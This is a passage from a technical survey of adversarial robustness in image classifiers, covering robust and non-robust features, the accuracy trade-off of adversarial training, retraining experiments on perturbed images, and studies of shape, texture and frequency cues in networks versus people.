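where I is the identity matrix and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If σ₁ to σ_d are the variances along the main directions of the cloud, this equals

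Σᵢ [(Cσᵢ / (Cσᵢ − 1))² − 1].

The formula requires C to be larger than 1 divided by the smallest variance. (The theorem as printed penalises the length of δ, but its proof uses the squared length.) For a given total variance, the loss rises least when all the variances are equal, which makes the two distances proportional. With C = 20 and two directions of variance 1, the loss rises by 0.22. If the variances are 1.9 and 0.1 instead, it rises by 3.05, of which 3 comes from the direction with variance 0.1.

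The attack in the theorem "adversarial vulnerability from misalignment" makes an input look improbable for its own class. The formula does not include the distance between the classes, so the theorem is less informative about wrong labels than its name suggests. If the other class is far away, the label may not change.

### What adversarial training changes, and when it costs accuracy

Adversarial training chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise the loss after the worst allowed change:

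min over θ of E[max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ)].

This objective does distinguish between robust and non-robust features. In the example with 10,000 weak features and a budget of 0.04, a weight of w on a weak feature adds 0.02w to the average score for the correct label, but lets the attacker subtract 0.04w, so the best weight is zero. A weight of w on the strong feature adds 0.90w and lets the attacker subtract only 0.04w. The resulting classifier uses only the strong feature and is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

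Tsipras and colleagues proved this for support vector machines, a standard kind of linear classifier. Their proof assumes weak features at least twice as strong as those in the example. They also trained linear classifiers on handwritten digits and found that ordinary training gave some weight even to weakly correlated features, while adversarial training gave them none. Ordinary training on the well-correlated features alone also produced a robust classifier.

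In the two-cloud model, the change is more gradual. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives a formula, closely related to earlier results, for the classifier that makes the fewest errors under attack. If the attacker can move inputs by a distance of up to B, which must be less than the length of μ, the best weights are

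(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ solves τ · ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖ = B.

The number τ acts like extra variance in every direction, which matters most where the data vary least. Suppose the class centres lie at ±2 in a wide direction with a standard deviation of 1, and at ±0.2 in a narrow direction with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate classifier gives these directions weights of 2 and 80. It is almost always right on unaltered inputs, but an attack of length 0.5 makes it almost always wrong. The formula changes the weights to about 1.54 and 0.67. The classifier is then right on 98.2% of unaltered inputs and 93.8% of attacked ones.

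The most accurate classifier is also the most robust one if the class centres differ only in directions with equal variance. Otherwise, the weights of the most accurate classifier and the most robust one point in different directions, and more data cannot remove the trade-off. Kumano proves this for linear transformers that learn a new task from examples in their input. Linear transformers are a simplified form of the networks behind language models. In tests with more realistic transformers on photographs, adversarial training also lowered ordinary accuracy.

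For data like the 10,000-feature example, Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier faces a trade-off between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy on attacked ones. Let p be the accuracy of the strong feature, and let the budget be at least twice the mean of a weak feature. A classifier with an error rate of e on ordinary inputs is then right on at most e · p/(1 − p) of attacked inputs. With p = 0.95, p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is right on at most 19% of attacked ones. If its ordinary accuracy is 96%, the limit is 76%.

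The factor comes from inputs whose features disagree. Suppose the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. Without an attack, this can be a −1 input with a misleading strong feature, which happens for 5% of −1 inputs. Under attack, it can be a +1 input with a correct strong feature, which happens for 95% of +1 inputs. The classifier has to give both the same label, so choosing −1 loses 19 times as much accuracy on attacked inputs as it gains on ordinary ones.

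*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes an informal version of this trade-off. The theorem depends on the strong feature being imperfect. If that feature were always right, a classifier could use it alone and be perfectly accurate and robust. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar case, in which such a classifier exists but training with standard losses still produces a fragile one. In that case, robust training does not reduce accuracy.

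*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) limits how far the most robust boundary can be from the most accurate one when a classifier's boundary can take any shape. The result assumes that the probabilities of the two classes vary continuously and separate clearly on either side of the most accurate boundary. The distance is at most a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners.

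Morris and colleagues contrast their result with earlier ones, which they attribute to overly simple classifiers. But the bound from Tsipras and colleagues applies to every classifier. The results are compatible because Morris and colleagues shrink the budget while keeping the data fixed, whereas Tsipras and colleagues choose a budget large enough to reverse the weak features. In the 10,000-feature example, a budget far below 0.0036 would also reduce accuracy only slightly.

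The guarantee is also of little practical use for images. With finite data, the proof needs at least about (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples in d dimensions, which is more than 10^1,000 for images of digits with 784 pixels and ε = 0.1.

### Which features gradient descent learns first

Even if a network could be both accurate and robust, training may not produce one. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) analyses which features a network learns through gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method of lowering the loss. In its artificial images, a few patches contain a strong, robust feature of the class, like a cat's ear, and many others contain a faint, non-robust one, like a trace of fur texture. All features are at right angles to one another, and the budget is large enough to erase the faint features but not the strong ones.

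A small network could classify these images with either kind of feature, but ordinary training makes it learn the faint, non-robust one. Early in training, the weight on each kind of feature grows in proportion to its own square, multiplied by the sum of the cubed strengths of that feature across the patches. In one simulation, each image had one robust patch of strength 2 and 15 non-robust patches of strength 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. If both weights start out equal, the non-robust one grows faster, and the squaring widens its lead. The robust weight has only about doubled by the time the non-robust one becomes large. The network then labels the training images correctly and the loss is close to zero, so further training does little to strengthen the robust feature.

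This outcome depends on the assumption that non-robust features have the larger sum. If the robust patch had a strength of 3 instead of 2, its sum would be 27, and the same rule would favour the robust feature. Li and Li also reported the predicted pattern on three collections of real images. But they used an ordinarily trained network to help make the test images for non-robust features, so the success of ordinary training on those images is partly built into the method.

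Adversarial training begins the same way. But once the network relies heavily enough on the faint features, the attack erases them from the training images and their weights stop growing. The robust weight keeps growing and eventually dominates. In the simulation, this switch came after about 150 rounds of training, and accuracy under attack was zero until then. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends this type of analysis to networks that learn from the outputs of a robust "teacher" network. It explains how a highly robust teacher can steer a student toward the wrong features and fail to make it more robust.

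Training can also produce a fragile network from features that are robust on their own. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, studied data in k clusters, with several clusters in each of two classes. The cluster centres have length √d and are at right angles to one another. A network with a separate unit for each cluster could resist changes of roughly √d. Gradient descent instead makes every unit respond to the average of all the clusters in a class, so the network fails after changes of roughly √(d/k). *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) had already shown that training can fail to find a robust network even when one exists, and *Feature Averaging* identifies what training finds instead.

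With 3,072 dimensions and ten clusters, the averaging network's boundary lies about 17.5 from a cluster centre, while the best possible distance is about 39. The proof assumes that the number of dimensions grows at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters, which requires far more dimensions than images have. Simulations with 3,072 dimensions and ten clusters still showed the averaging. Labelling each cluster separately during training prevented it. On real photographs, networks trained on ten classes also resisted attacks on a two-class task better than networks trained only on the two merged classes.

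The type of unit also matters. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) conjectured that networks with ordinary units learn averages of clusters, while networks whose units respond according to a third or higher power learn each cluster separately. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proved that a network with such polynomial units can reach the best possible robustness on clustered data without training on adversarial examples. Li and Li's network also has units with a cubic response to small inputs, but it learns fragile features because their data contain many faint patterns that predict the label. The outcome depends on both the training method and the data.

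Training for longer may help very little. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a network with two units and two training points, at −1 and +1. The most robust boundary is at 0. Gradient descent moves toward it, but for almost every starting point the remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. At that rate, halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps. If getting within a certain distance takes a thousand steps, getting within half of it takes about a million, and within a quarter about a trillion.

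## Training experiments: models that learn from images labelled wrongly

The mathematical arguments don't establish whether photographs contain many faint patterns that predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues looked for such patterns by training networks on photographs whose labels would nearly all look wrong to a person. The networks still learned to recognise ordinary photographs.

### Learning from perturbations alone

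The experiment has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. Choose a new class for each photograph, and compute a small perturbation that makes the network assign the photograph to that class.
3. Label the altered photograph with the new class. A bird with a faint perturbation towards "cat" goes into the new training set as a cat.
4. Train a fresh network on the relabelled pictures alone, and test it on untouched photographs with their correct labels.

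Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They limited each perturbation to a length of 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that length typically changes each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture by about two levels out of 255. If the perturbations exploited only accidents of the first network, the second network would learn nothing about real cats from them and would be right about 10% of the time, as if it were guessing.

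They chose the new classes in two ways. With random targets, any picture could receive any class. With fixed targets, every picture received the next class in the list, so all birds were labelled "cat" and all deer "dog". The table gives accuracy on untouched test photographs.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
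| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a set of larger photographs sorted into nine groups of animals. Of the 203 original ImageNet classes it includes, 118 are dog breeds, so those results depend heavily on how well a network recognises dogs. The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret. They also held on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, where the networks scored 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed ones.

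### Why fixed targets are the stronger test

With random targets, a bird is as likely to be labelled "truck" as "cat", so outlines and colours should not predict the label. However, the perturbation can make them slightly predictive again. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply to comments on their experiment published in the online journal *Distill*. They describe a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels reduce its correlation with the label to zero, but an attacker who can move the feature by 0.1 towards the new label raises the correlation to 0.1. A network may still learn from this weak correlation, and the feature is at full strength in unaltered photographs.

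Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10. He took ten features from a simple robust classifier, each a weighted sum of pixel values, and trained a new classifier on these alone. Trained with the random-target pictures, it labelled 23.5% of untouched photographs correctly. Goh compared this with a total accuracy of 88%, but that figure is for restricted ImageNet. The matching figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%. Since guessing gives 10%, the leak accounts for about a quarter of what the network had learned. This is a minimum, because more complex robust features could leak more.

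Fixed targets make the visible features misleading. A network can fit the whole training set by learning, for example, that bird shapes mean "cat", but it will then mislabel nearly every unaltered photograph. Goh's ten features gave only 6.8% accuracy with fixed targets, which is worse than guessing, so the 43.7% accuracy must come from something else. Goh accepted that non-robust features plausibly explain most of it.

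Ilyas and colleagues also measured how often the fixed-target network followed the visible rule. They shifted the labels of the test photographs in the same way as the training labels, so that "cat" became the right answer for a bird. The network's answers matched these shifted labels on only 16.2% of the photographs.

The control used perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network instead of an ordinary one. Changes this small rarely alter such a network's answer, so they should add few fragile patterns of the new class. A fresh network trained on these fixed-target pictures matched the true labels on 5.8% of photographs and the shifted labels on 65.5%, so it had learned the visible rule. With random targets, the control scored 25.2%, close to the leak Goh measured.

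Eric Wallace, another commentator, suggested that the second network might be copying the first. He showed that a network can also learn from unaltered pictures that an earlier model has labelled wrongly. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that copying takes place, but argued that the second network copies features. If a model labels a horse on grass as a frog, a network trained on that label still learns that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is often true. The second network could not have copied the first one's weights, since the experiment also worked when the two had different designs. If the copied features did not predict real labels, the second network would do badly on real photographs.

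*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) points out that someone could use this effect to corrupt a training set without leaving a wrong label or an odd-looking picture. They would perturb each picture towards the next class and keep its correct label. Faint cat patterns would then accompany the label "bird", and a network trained on these pictures should call many unaltered cats birds. By symmetry with the original result, Nakkiran estimated that 43.7% of answers would shift in this way.

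### Replications and other kinds of image

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). They obtained 62.0% accuracy with random targets, almost the same as in 2019. With fixed targets they obtained 33.4%, which is ten points lower than in 2019 but still more than three times what guessing would give.

The result also extends beyond everyday photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random-target version on five collections of small medical images. Networks trained only on the relabelled images did better than chance on all five. They reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Mouton and colleagues did not use fixed targets, so leaked robust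 features may explain part of these scores.

Adversarial training, which discourages a model from relying on fragile patterns, lowered accuracy on the tissue slides from 89% to 76%. But when the test images were blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded, the adversarially trained network scored 46% and the ordinary one 25%. A hospital with a different scanner might therefore do better with the adversarially trained network, although the study used artificial damage and not images from other hospitals.

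Even on unaltered pictures, a pattern that helps on average can mislead a network in a particular case. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.0% of them, and the adversarially trained network alone was right on 4.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 4.3% to fragile patterns that point to the wrong class. When they filtered out fine detail, the ordinary network correctly labelled about a third of the photographs in that 4.3%. Some of both results would occur without fragile patterns. Any two imperfect networks disagree on some pictures, and the ordinary network had mislabelled all of these photographs, so its score on them could only rise. The 4.3% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the effect of fragile patterns for this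 pair of networks.

### Transfer between designs

Shared fragile patterns could also explain why perturbations transfer between networks of different designs. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the fixed-target pictures made with a ResNet-50, then measured their accuracy on untouched photographs. They also trained the same five designs on normal data and counted how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled them. The designs that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also the easiest to fool.

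Five designs are a small sample, and designs that resemble a ResNet-50 could score high on both measurements for other reasons. But the result connects two measurements that had no obvious link, and it fits the explanation better than the idea that each network has weaknesses unique to it.

### Removing the fragile patterns

A companion experiment removed non-robust features from the training pictures. If those features make networks fragile, a network trained in the ordinary way on the altered pictures should be more robust.

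Ilyas and colleagues could not delete the features directly, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each training picture, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same values as the training picture in the network's last internal layer, from which the network computes the class scores. They gave the result the training picture's label. Any feature that the adversarially trained network did not use stayed roughly as it was in the unrelated picture, so it no longer predicted the label. For comparison, they made a second set of pictures in the same way with an ordinary network.

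The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test photographs, before and after attacks limited by ordinary distance.

| Training method and data | Untouched | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, filtered by an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, filtered by a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
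| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The training method was the same in the first three rows, so the gain in the third must come from the pictures. This rules out the network's design or the way it learns as the whole explanation for adversarial examples. But adversarial training on the original pictures gives far more protection, so either the filter let some fragile features through or something else also makes networks fragile.

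### Models that learn without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether fragile patterns are useful to models that learn in other ways. They used three kinds of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled pictures. Contrastive learning trains the network to match altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove added noise. A simple classifier then learns to predict labels from the network's features.

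Li and colleagues trained these networks on CIFAR-10 pictures filtered by an ordinary network and by a robust one. They divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same training method reached with normal pictures, so a score of 1 would mean no loss of accuracy. Across the three self-supervised methods and ordinary training with labels, the lowest score was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Non-robust features worked well only for networks trained with labels.

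Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, rather than real features. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) also treats the finding as a problem for the theory. But Ilyas and colleagues claimed only that the patterns predict labels, which they do. Training without labels does little to make a network keep a faint pattern that is mainly useful for predicting them. Contrastive learning also heavily crops and recolours the training pictures, which could destroy faint patterns before the network can learn them.

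The reverse test supports a milder conclusion, that each way of learning seems to have fragile patterns of its own. When Li and colleagues extracted fragile patterns from a contrastive network, other contrastive networks reached 60% accuracy with them, while networks trained with labels reached 19%. This also limits the account of why adversarial examples transfer between networks. They passed easily between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks that had learned in different ways, even when those shared a design.

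Perturbations aimed at the contrastive training goal lowered a contrastive model's labelling accuracy only from 79% to 70%. A simpler attack, which pushed the network's internal features away from those of the original picture, lowered it to 33%.

Li and colleagues also questioned the companion experiment. They attacked networks trained on the robustly filtered pictures with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. When the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4 levels out of 255, a network trained with labels was still about 12% accurate. Without routine steps such as randomly flipping and cropping the training pictures, its accuracy fell to 4%. In a related test, contrastive learning on filtered pictures gave almost no robustness, at 0.2%.

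### Real patterns or artefacts

Whether such features are "real" is partly a philosophical question. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that the debate has relied too heavily on classing these features as either signal or noise. The retraining experiments show that the patterns are more than noise, since noise in one set of pictures would not help a model label new ones. But a pattern that predicts well can still be an artefact, added by the method of observation.

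One of his examples is lens flare. The bright rings in a photograph show where the light source is, even though there were no rings in the scene. Another example, from mathematics, is the overshoot that appears next to a sudden jump in a signal when a sum of smooth waves approximates it. The overshoot accurately locates the jump but gives a poor estimate of the signal's value there. In both cases, whether to trust the pattern depends on what one wants to know.

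Buckner gives equal weight to the opposite mistake, which is to dismiss a real pattern as an artefact because people cannot see it. Many birds see colours that people cannot, so plumage that looks dull to a person may look vivid to a bird. Similarly, some of the patterns that networks use could be real properties of cats that people do not see.

He proposes two practical tests. The first is whether many different methods find the same pattern, which would make it less likely to be a by-product of one of them. The second is whether changing the pattern changes other things in the world, which would show that it is more than a trace left by the instrument. The evidence on the first test is mixed, because the patterns recur across network designs but much less across ways of learning. The medical results are also inconclusive, because blurring an image would destroy both a scanner's faint signature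 and a real detail of the tissue.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The 2019 paper is titled "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features". Nakkiran showed that they can also be bugs, by which he meant quirks of one trained network that are unrelated to the data.

He changed the attack so that the perturbation still had to make the target network give the wrong label, but ten other networks, trained on the same data from different starting weights, had to keep giving the right one. This steers the attack away from patterns that the networks share. He then used these perturbations in the fixed-target experiment and compared them with standard ones. In the first two rows of the table, the largest change allowed is 8 levels out of 255. In the last two, the limit is an ordinary distance of 2.5.

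| Perturbation | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | Retrained network matches true labels | Retrained network matches shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, largest change | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, largest change | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, distance | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, distance | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

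Nakkiran's perturbations fool their target almost every time but hardly ever fool another network. A new network trained on the perturbed images learns the visible rule and nothing about real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues had found that a network trained on fixed-target pictures follows the faint patterns more often than the visible ones. The first of Nakkiran's standard rows shows the reverse, so this preference depends on how the perturbations are made.

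Nakkiran also built a task without any fragile patterns to learn. Each picture was all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can separate the two classes even if every pixel changes by 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. Yet a network trained until it had memorised 10,000 such pictures, including the wrong labels, gave a different answer on almost every test picture when the pixels changed by 0.01. The same network was still robust after a single pass through the data, and became fragile by fitting the wrong labels in later passes.

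Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had not meant that all adversarial examples are features. They had claimed that fixing bugs will not eliminate the problem, because standard attacks also change patterns that do predict the label. They added that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between transfer and learning, since models failed to learn from the perturbations that did not transfer.

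The retraining experiment cannot show how many failures come from each cause. A new network learns from tens of thousands of perturbations at once, and it can succeed even if many of them contain nothing useful. The experiment shows that non-robust features are enough to train a working classifier and that ordinary attacks alter them, but it does not explain why a network misreads any particular picture. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another explanation, based on how features overlap inside a network.

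Crawford and colleagues tried to estimate how many adversarial examples exploit bugs in a single network and how many exploit patterns that other networks also learn. They trained four more networks of the same design as the target and measured how much each successful adversarial example changed their average output. They scaled the measure so that 1 is the usual difference in output between pictures of the two classes involved. A score close to 0 means that only the target network was fooled, which suggests a bug. On CIFAR-10, the share of examples that scored below 0.1 was 40% when pixel values could change by up to 3 levels, 15% at 5 levels and 0.2% at 8 levels. An attack limited to small changes therefore often has to use quirks of the target network, while larger changes let it reverse patterns that all five networks share.

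The estimate assumes that whatever fools sibling networks is a true pattern in the data, but networks of the same design could also share a quirk. A separate check by Crawford and colleagues gives the assumption some support. They flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured adversarial pictures slightly, as they had done with ordinary pictures during training. Standard adversarial examples kept their false label 95% of the time, but 86% of those made with Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label, as expected if they depended on a coincidence that small changes would destroy.

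The same measure suggests why filtered pictures give so little protection. In tests by Crawford and colleagues, an ordinary network trained on robustly filtered pictures was right on 42% of pictures attacked with a budget of 3 levels, and on only 2% at 8 levels. An adversarially trained network was right on 83% and 62%. Li and colleagues had taken this kind of gap as a sign that robust features may not be enough and that the model itself has to change. If so, most successful attacks on the network trained on filtered pictures should have been bugs, but at 8 levels only about 10% scored below 0.1 on the measure.

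Crawford and colleagues then used that network as a filter for a second set of pictures, which looked like those from an ordinary network. The network had gone back to using fragile patterns, although its training pictures were meant to exclude them. The researchers suggest that robust features are partly built from non-robust ones, so a network that learns robust features from a picture also learns non-robust ones. If they are right, the filtering experiment has not yet tested what happens when a network learns from robust features alone.

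## Controlled stimuli: which patterns models use and people do not

The retraining experiments showed that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, but they did not identify those patterns. Researchers can test what a model uses more directly by altering or removing one kind of information, such as texture, fine detail or the quiet parts of speech, and measuring how much accuracy drops. Testing people on the same pictures or recordings shows where people and models differ.

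### Shape against texture

In ordinary photographs, a cat's shape (its outline and the arrangement of its parts) appears together with its texture (the repeating pattern of its fur). In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. For example, they gave a cat the skin of an elephant using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. Whether a person or model labels the result a cat or an elephant shows whether they followed the shape or the texture.

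The researchers combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 pictures of textures to make 1,280 of these images, in 16 everyday categories. They used only source pictures that all four networks in the study labelled correctly, so unfamiliar shapes or textures should not have decided the outcome. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then clicked an icon for one of the categories. Across this and eight other experiments, the study had 97 participants and 48,560 trials. The networks were all trained on ImageNet and were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole picture.

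| | Answers that followed the shape | Answers that followed the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These figures leave out answers that matched neither cue. Such answers were fairly common because both people and networks found many of the images hard to recognise.

Simpler tests in the same study also suggested that the networks rely more on texture than people do. The networks did about as well as people on ordinary photographs, greyscale photographs and pure textures, but much worse on black silhouettes, and worse still on drawings that showed only edges. However, the networks might have done worse on silhouettes and drawings only because their training included neither. Geirhos and colleagues gave more weight to the conflict images because they look more like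 ordinary photographs.

ImageNet seems to favour networks that use texture. One network design in the study could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain an object's outline, yet its top five labels included the right one for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. The researchers then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. On these pictures, the same design scored 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures followed the shape in 81% of its answers to the conflict images, up from 22% with the original pictures. The preference for texture therefore depends heavily on the training pictures, as one would expect if training favours whatever predicts the label.

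### Removing one kind of information at a time

A model that follows texture when the cues conflict may not need texture to recognise an ordinary photograph. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the conflict images made texture unusually prominent, because style transfer spread it over the background as well as the object. Style transfer also carried over colours and pieces of outline from the texture picture. The icons people clicked on showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

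Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from 800 ordinary photographs. They cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt the overall shape. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up the object's parts, which they call local shape. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photograph to greyscale. Twenty participants saw the photographs for 200 milliseconds and chose a category from a written list. No participant saw more than one version of the same photograph.

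The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained after each change.

| | 3 by 3 tiles shuffled | 6 by 6 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
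| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when the researchers shuffled the small tiles. Each tile was about 37 pixels wide, so its texture survived almost intact. A model that only counted small patches of texture would have lost little accuracy. This is good evidence that such networks do not recognise objects by texture alone.

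The experiment is weaker evidence that local shape matters more to models than texture, because the changes were not equally strong. By the researchers' measurements, shuffling 6 by 6 tiles left about 18% of the shape information, while smoothing left about 52% of the texture. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the tiles. The researchers chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 was very confident about them, which may favour cues that this kind of network uses.

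The comparison with people is more reliable because people and the networks received the same images. Smoothing the texture reduced people's accuracy by about 2% and the basic ResNet-50's by about 20%. Despite the paper's title, this older network still depended on texture far more than people did.

Modern training considerably narrowed the gap between networks and people, even when a network's design stayed the same. The network closest to people was CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. Newer training helped some networks less than others. EfficientNet kept only 24.0% of its accuracy after the 6 by 6 shuffle, and MobileNetV3 kept even less.

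The cues networks use also vary with the subject matter. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on medical images and on aerial and satellite images. The medical networks depended more on colour than networks for everyday photographs did, and the aerial and satellite networks depended more on texture. Fields and residential areas look like textures from above, so texture is a sensible cue for those images.

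Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the conflict images. They asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in single images. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When convolutional networks could choose any of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, they named the correct shape for only 4% of the images and the correct texture for 21%. A ratio between two such low figures is a poor measure of how well a network uses either cue, because a network with 8% on shape and 2% on texture would get the same score as one with 80% and 20%.

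Kim and colleagues made 6,000 new images that each show almost only one cue, either shape or texture. Ten categories are easy to recognise by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. For each image, a network scores 1 if the correct label comes first in its ranking, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. A standard ResNet-50's texture score made up 0.49 of its combined shape and texture score, so it did about equally well on the two cues. With the older images, the texture share was 0.77.

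The two figures are compatible because they come from different tests. The new images contain no competing cue, so they test which cues a network can recognise, while the older images test which cue it follows when cues conflict. Convolutional networks with basic ImageNet training still usually follow texture in such conflicts, and removing texture impairs their recognition more than it impairs people's. The evidence no longer supports the stronger claims that these networks identify everyday objects mainly by texture, or that every convolutional network must do so.

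Dividing patterns into shape and texture may also be too coarse. The 2025 study *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* scored 86 networks on how well they process the arrangement of parts across a whole object. It found that neither a network's ImageNet accuracy nor its preference for shape or texture fully explained its score. A network can prefer shape in a conflict test by responding to a distinctive part, such as an ear, without using the outline of the whole animal.

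### Fine detail

Another way to divide a picture is by how fine its patterns are. Any picture is a sum of many wave patterns, each with light and dark stripes of a certain width. Spatial frequency is the number of waves that fit across the picture. Low frequencies produce broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies produce thin lines, hair and grain. Blurring a picture removes its high frequencies, and the opposite filter leaves only the fine detail.

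Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs that contained only the highest frequencies. People could barely see these patterns until the researchers amplified the contrast, but the networks labelled about half of the pictures correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. When the pictures contained only the lowest frequencies, they looked like simple blobs of colour, but networks still labelled more than 30% correctly.

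This proves that nearly invisible detail contains a great deal of information about the label, but not that an ordinary network uses it, because these networks had nothing else to learn from. Other researchers have therefore filtered the pictures only after training. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports that an ordinary network was right on only 18.6% of heavily blurred CIFAR-10 pictures, while a network encouraged during training to use low frequencies was right on 78.3%. The blurred pictures still contained enough information to recognize most of them, so the ordinary network must have depended on detail it didn't need.

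Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, show eight images from CIFAR-10, each split into a low-frequency part, which looked almost identical to the original, and a high-frequency part, which people could barely make out. A neural network labelled the original and the high-frequency part correctly but mislabelled the low-frequency part.

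They selected those eight pictures to illustrate the effect, which was more modest in their broader test. A network trained only on low-frequency parts, split at the same point, was right on 75.2% of ordinary test pictures. One trained only on high-frequency parts was right on 10.0%, no better than guessing. This does not conflict with the result of Yin and colleagues, because they also filtered the test pictures. A network trained on fine detail alone can recognise that detail when nothing else is present, but may fail when the much stronger low frequencies are restored.

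### The frequency bands of networks and people

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) compared people with networks directly in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, using a method from research on hearing. They added random noise to images, confined to one narrow band of frequencies at a time. An observer depends on the bands where noise makes objects hard to recognise.

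The researchers tested 14 people and 76 networks on 1,100 greyscale photographs with reduced contrast, in 16 categories. They added noise in seven frequency bands and at four strengths. For each band, they found the strength at which accuracy dropped to 50%, then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results. The width of the curve, measured in octaves (doublings of frequency), shows how wide a range of frequencies the person or network is sensitive to.

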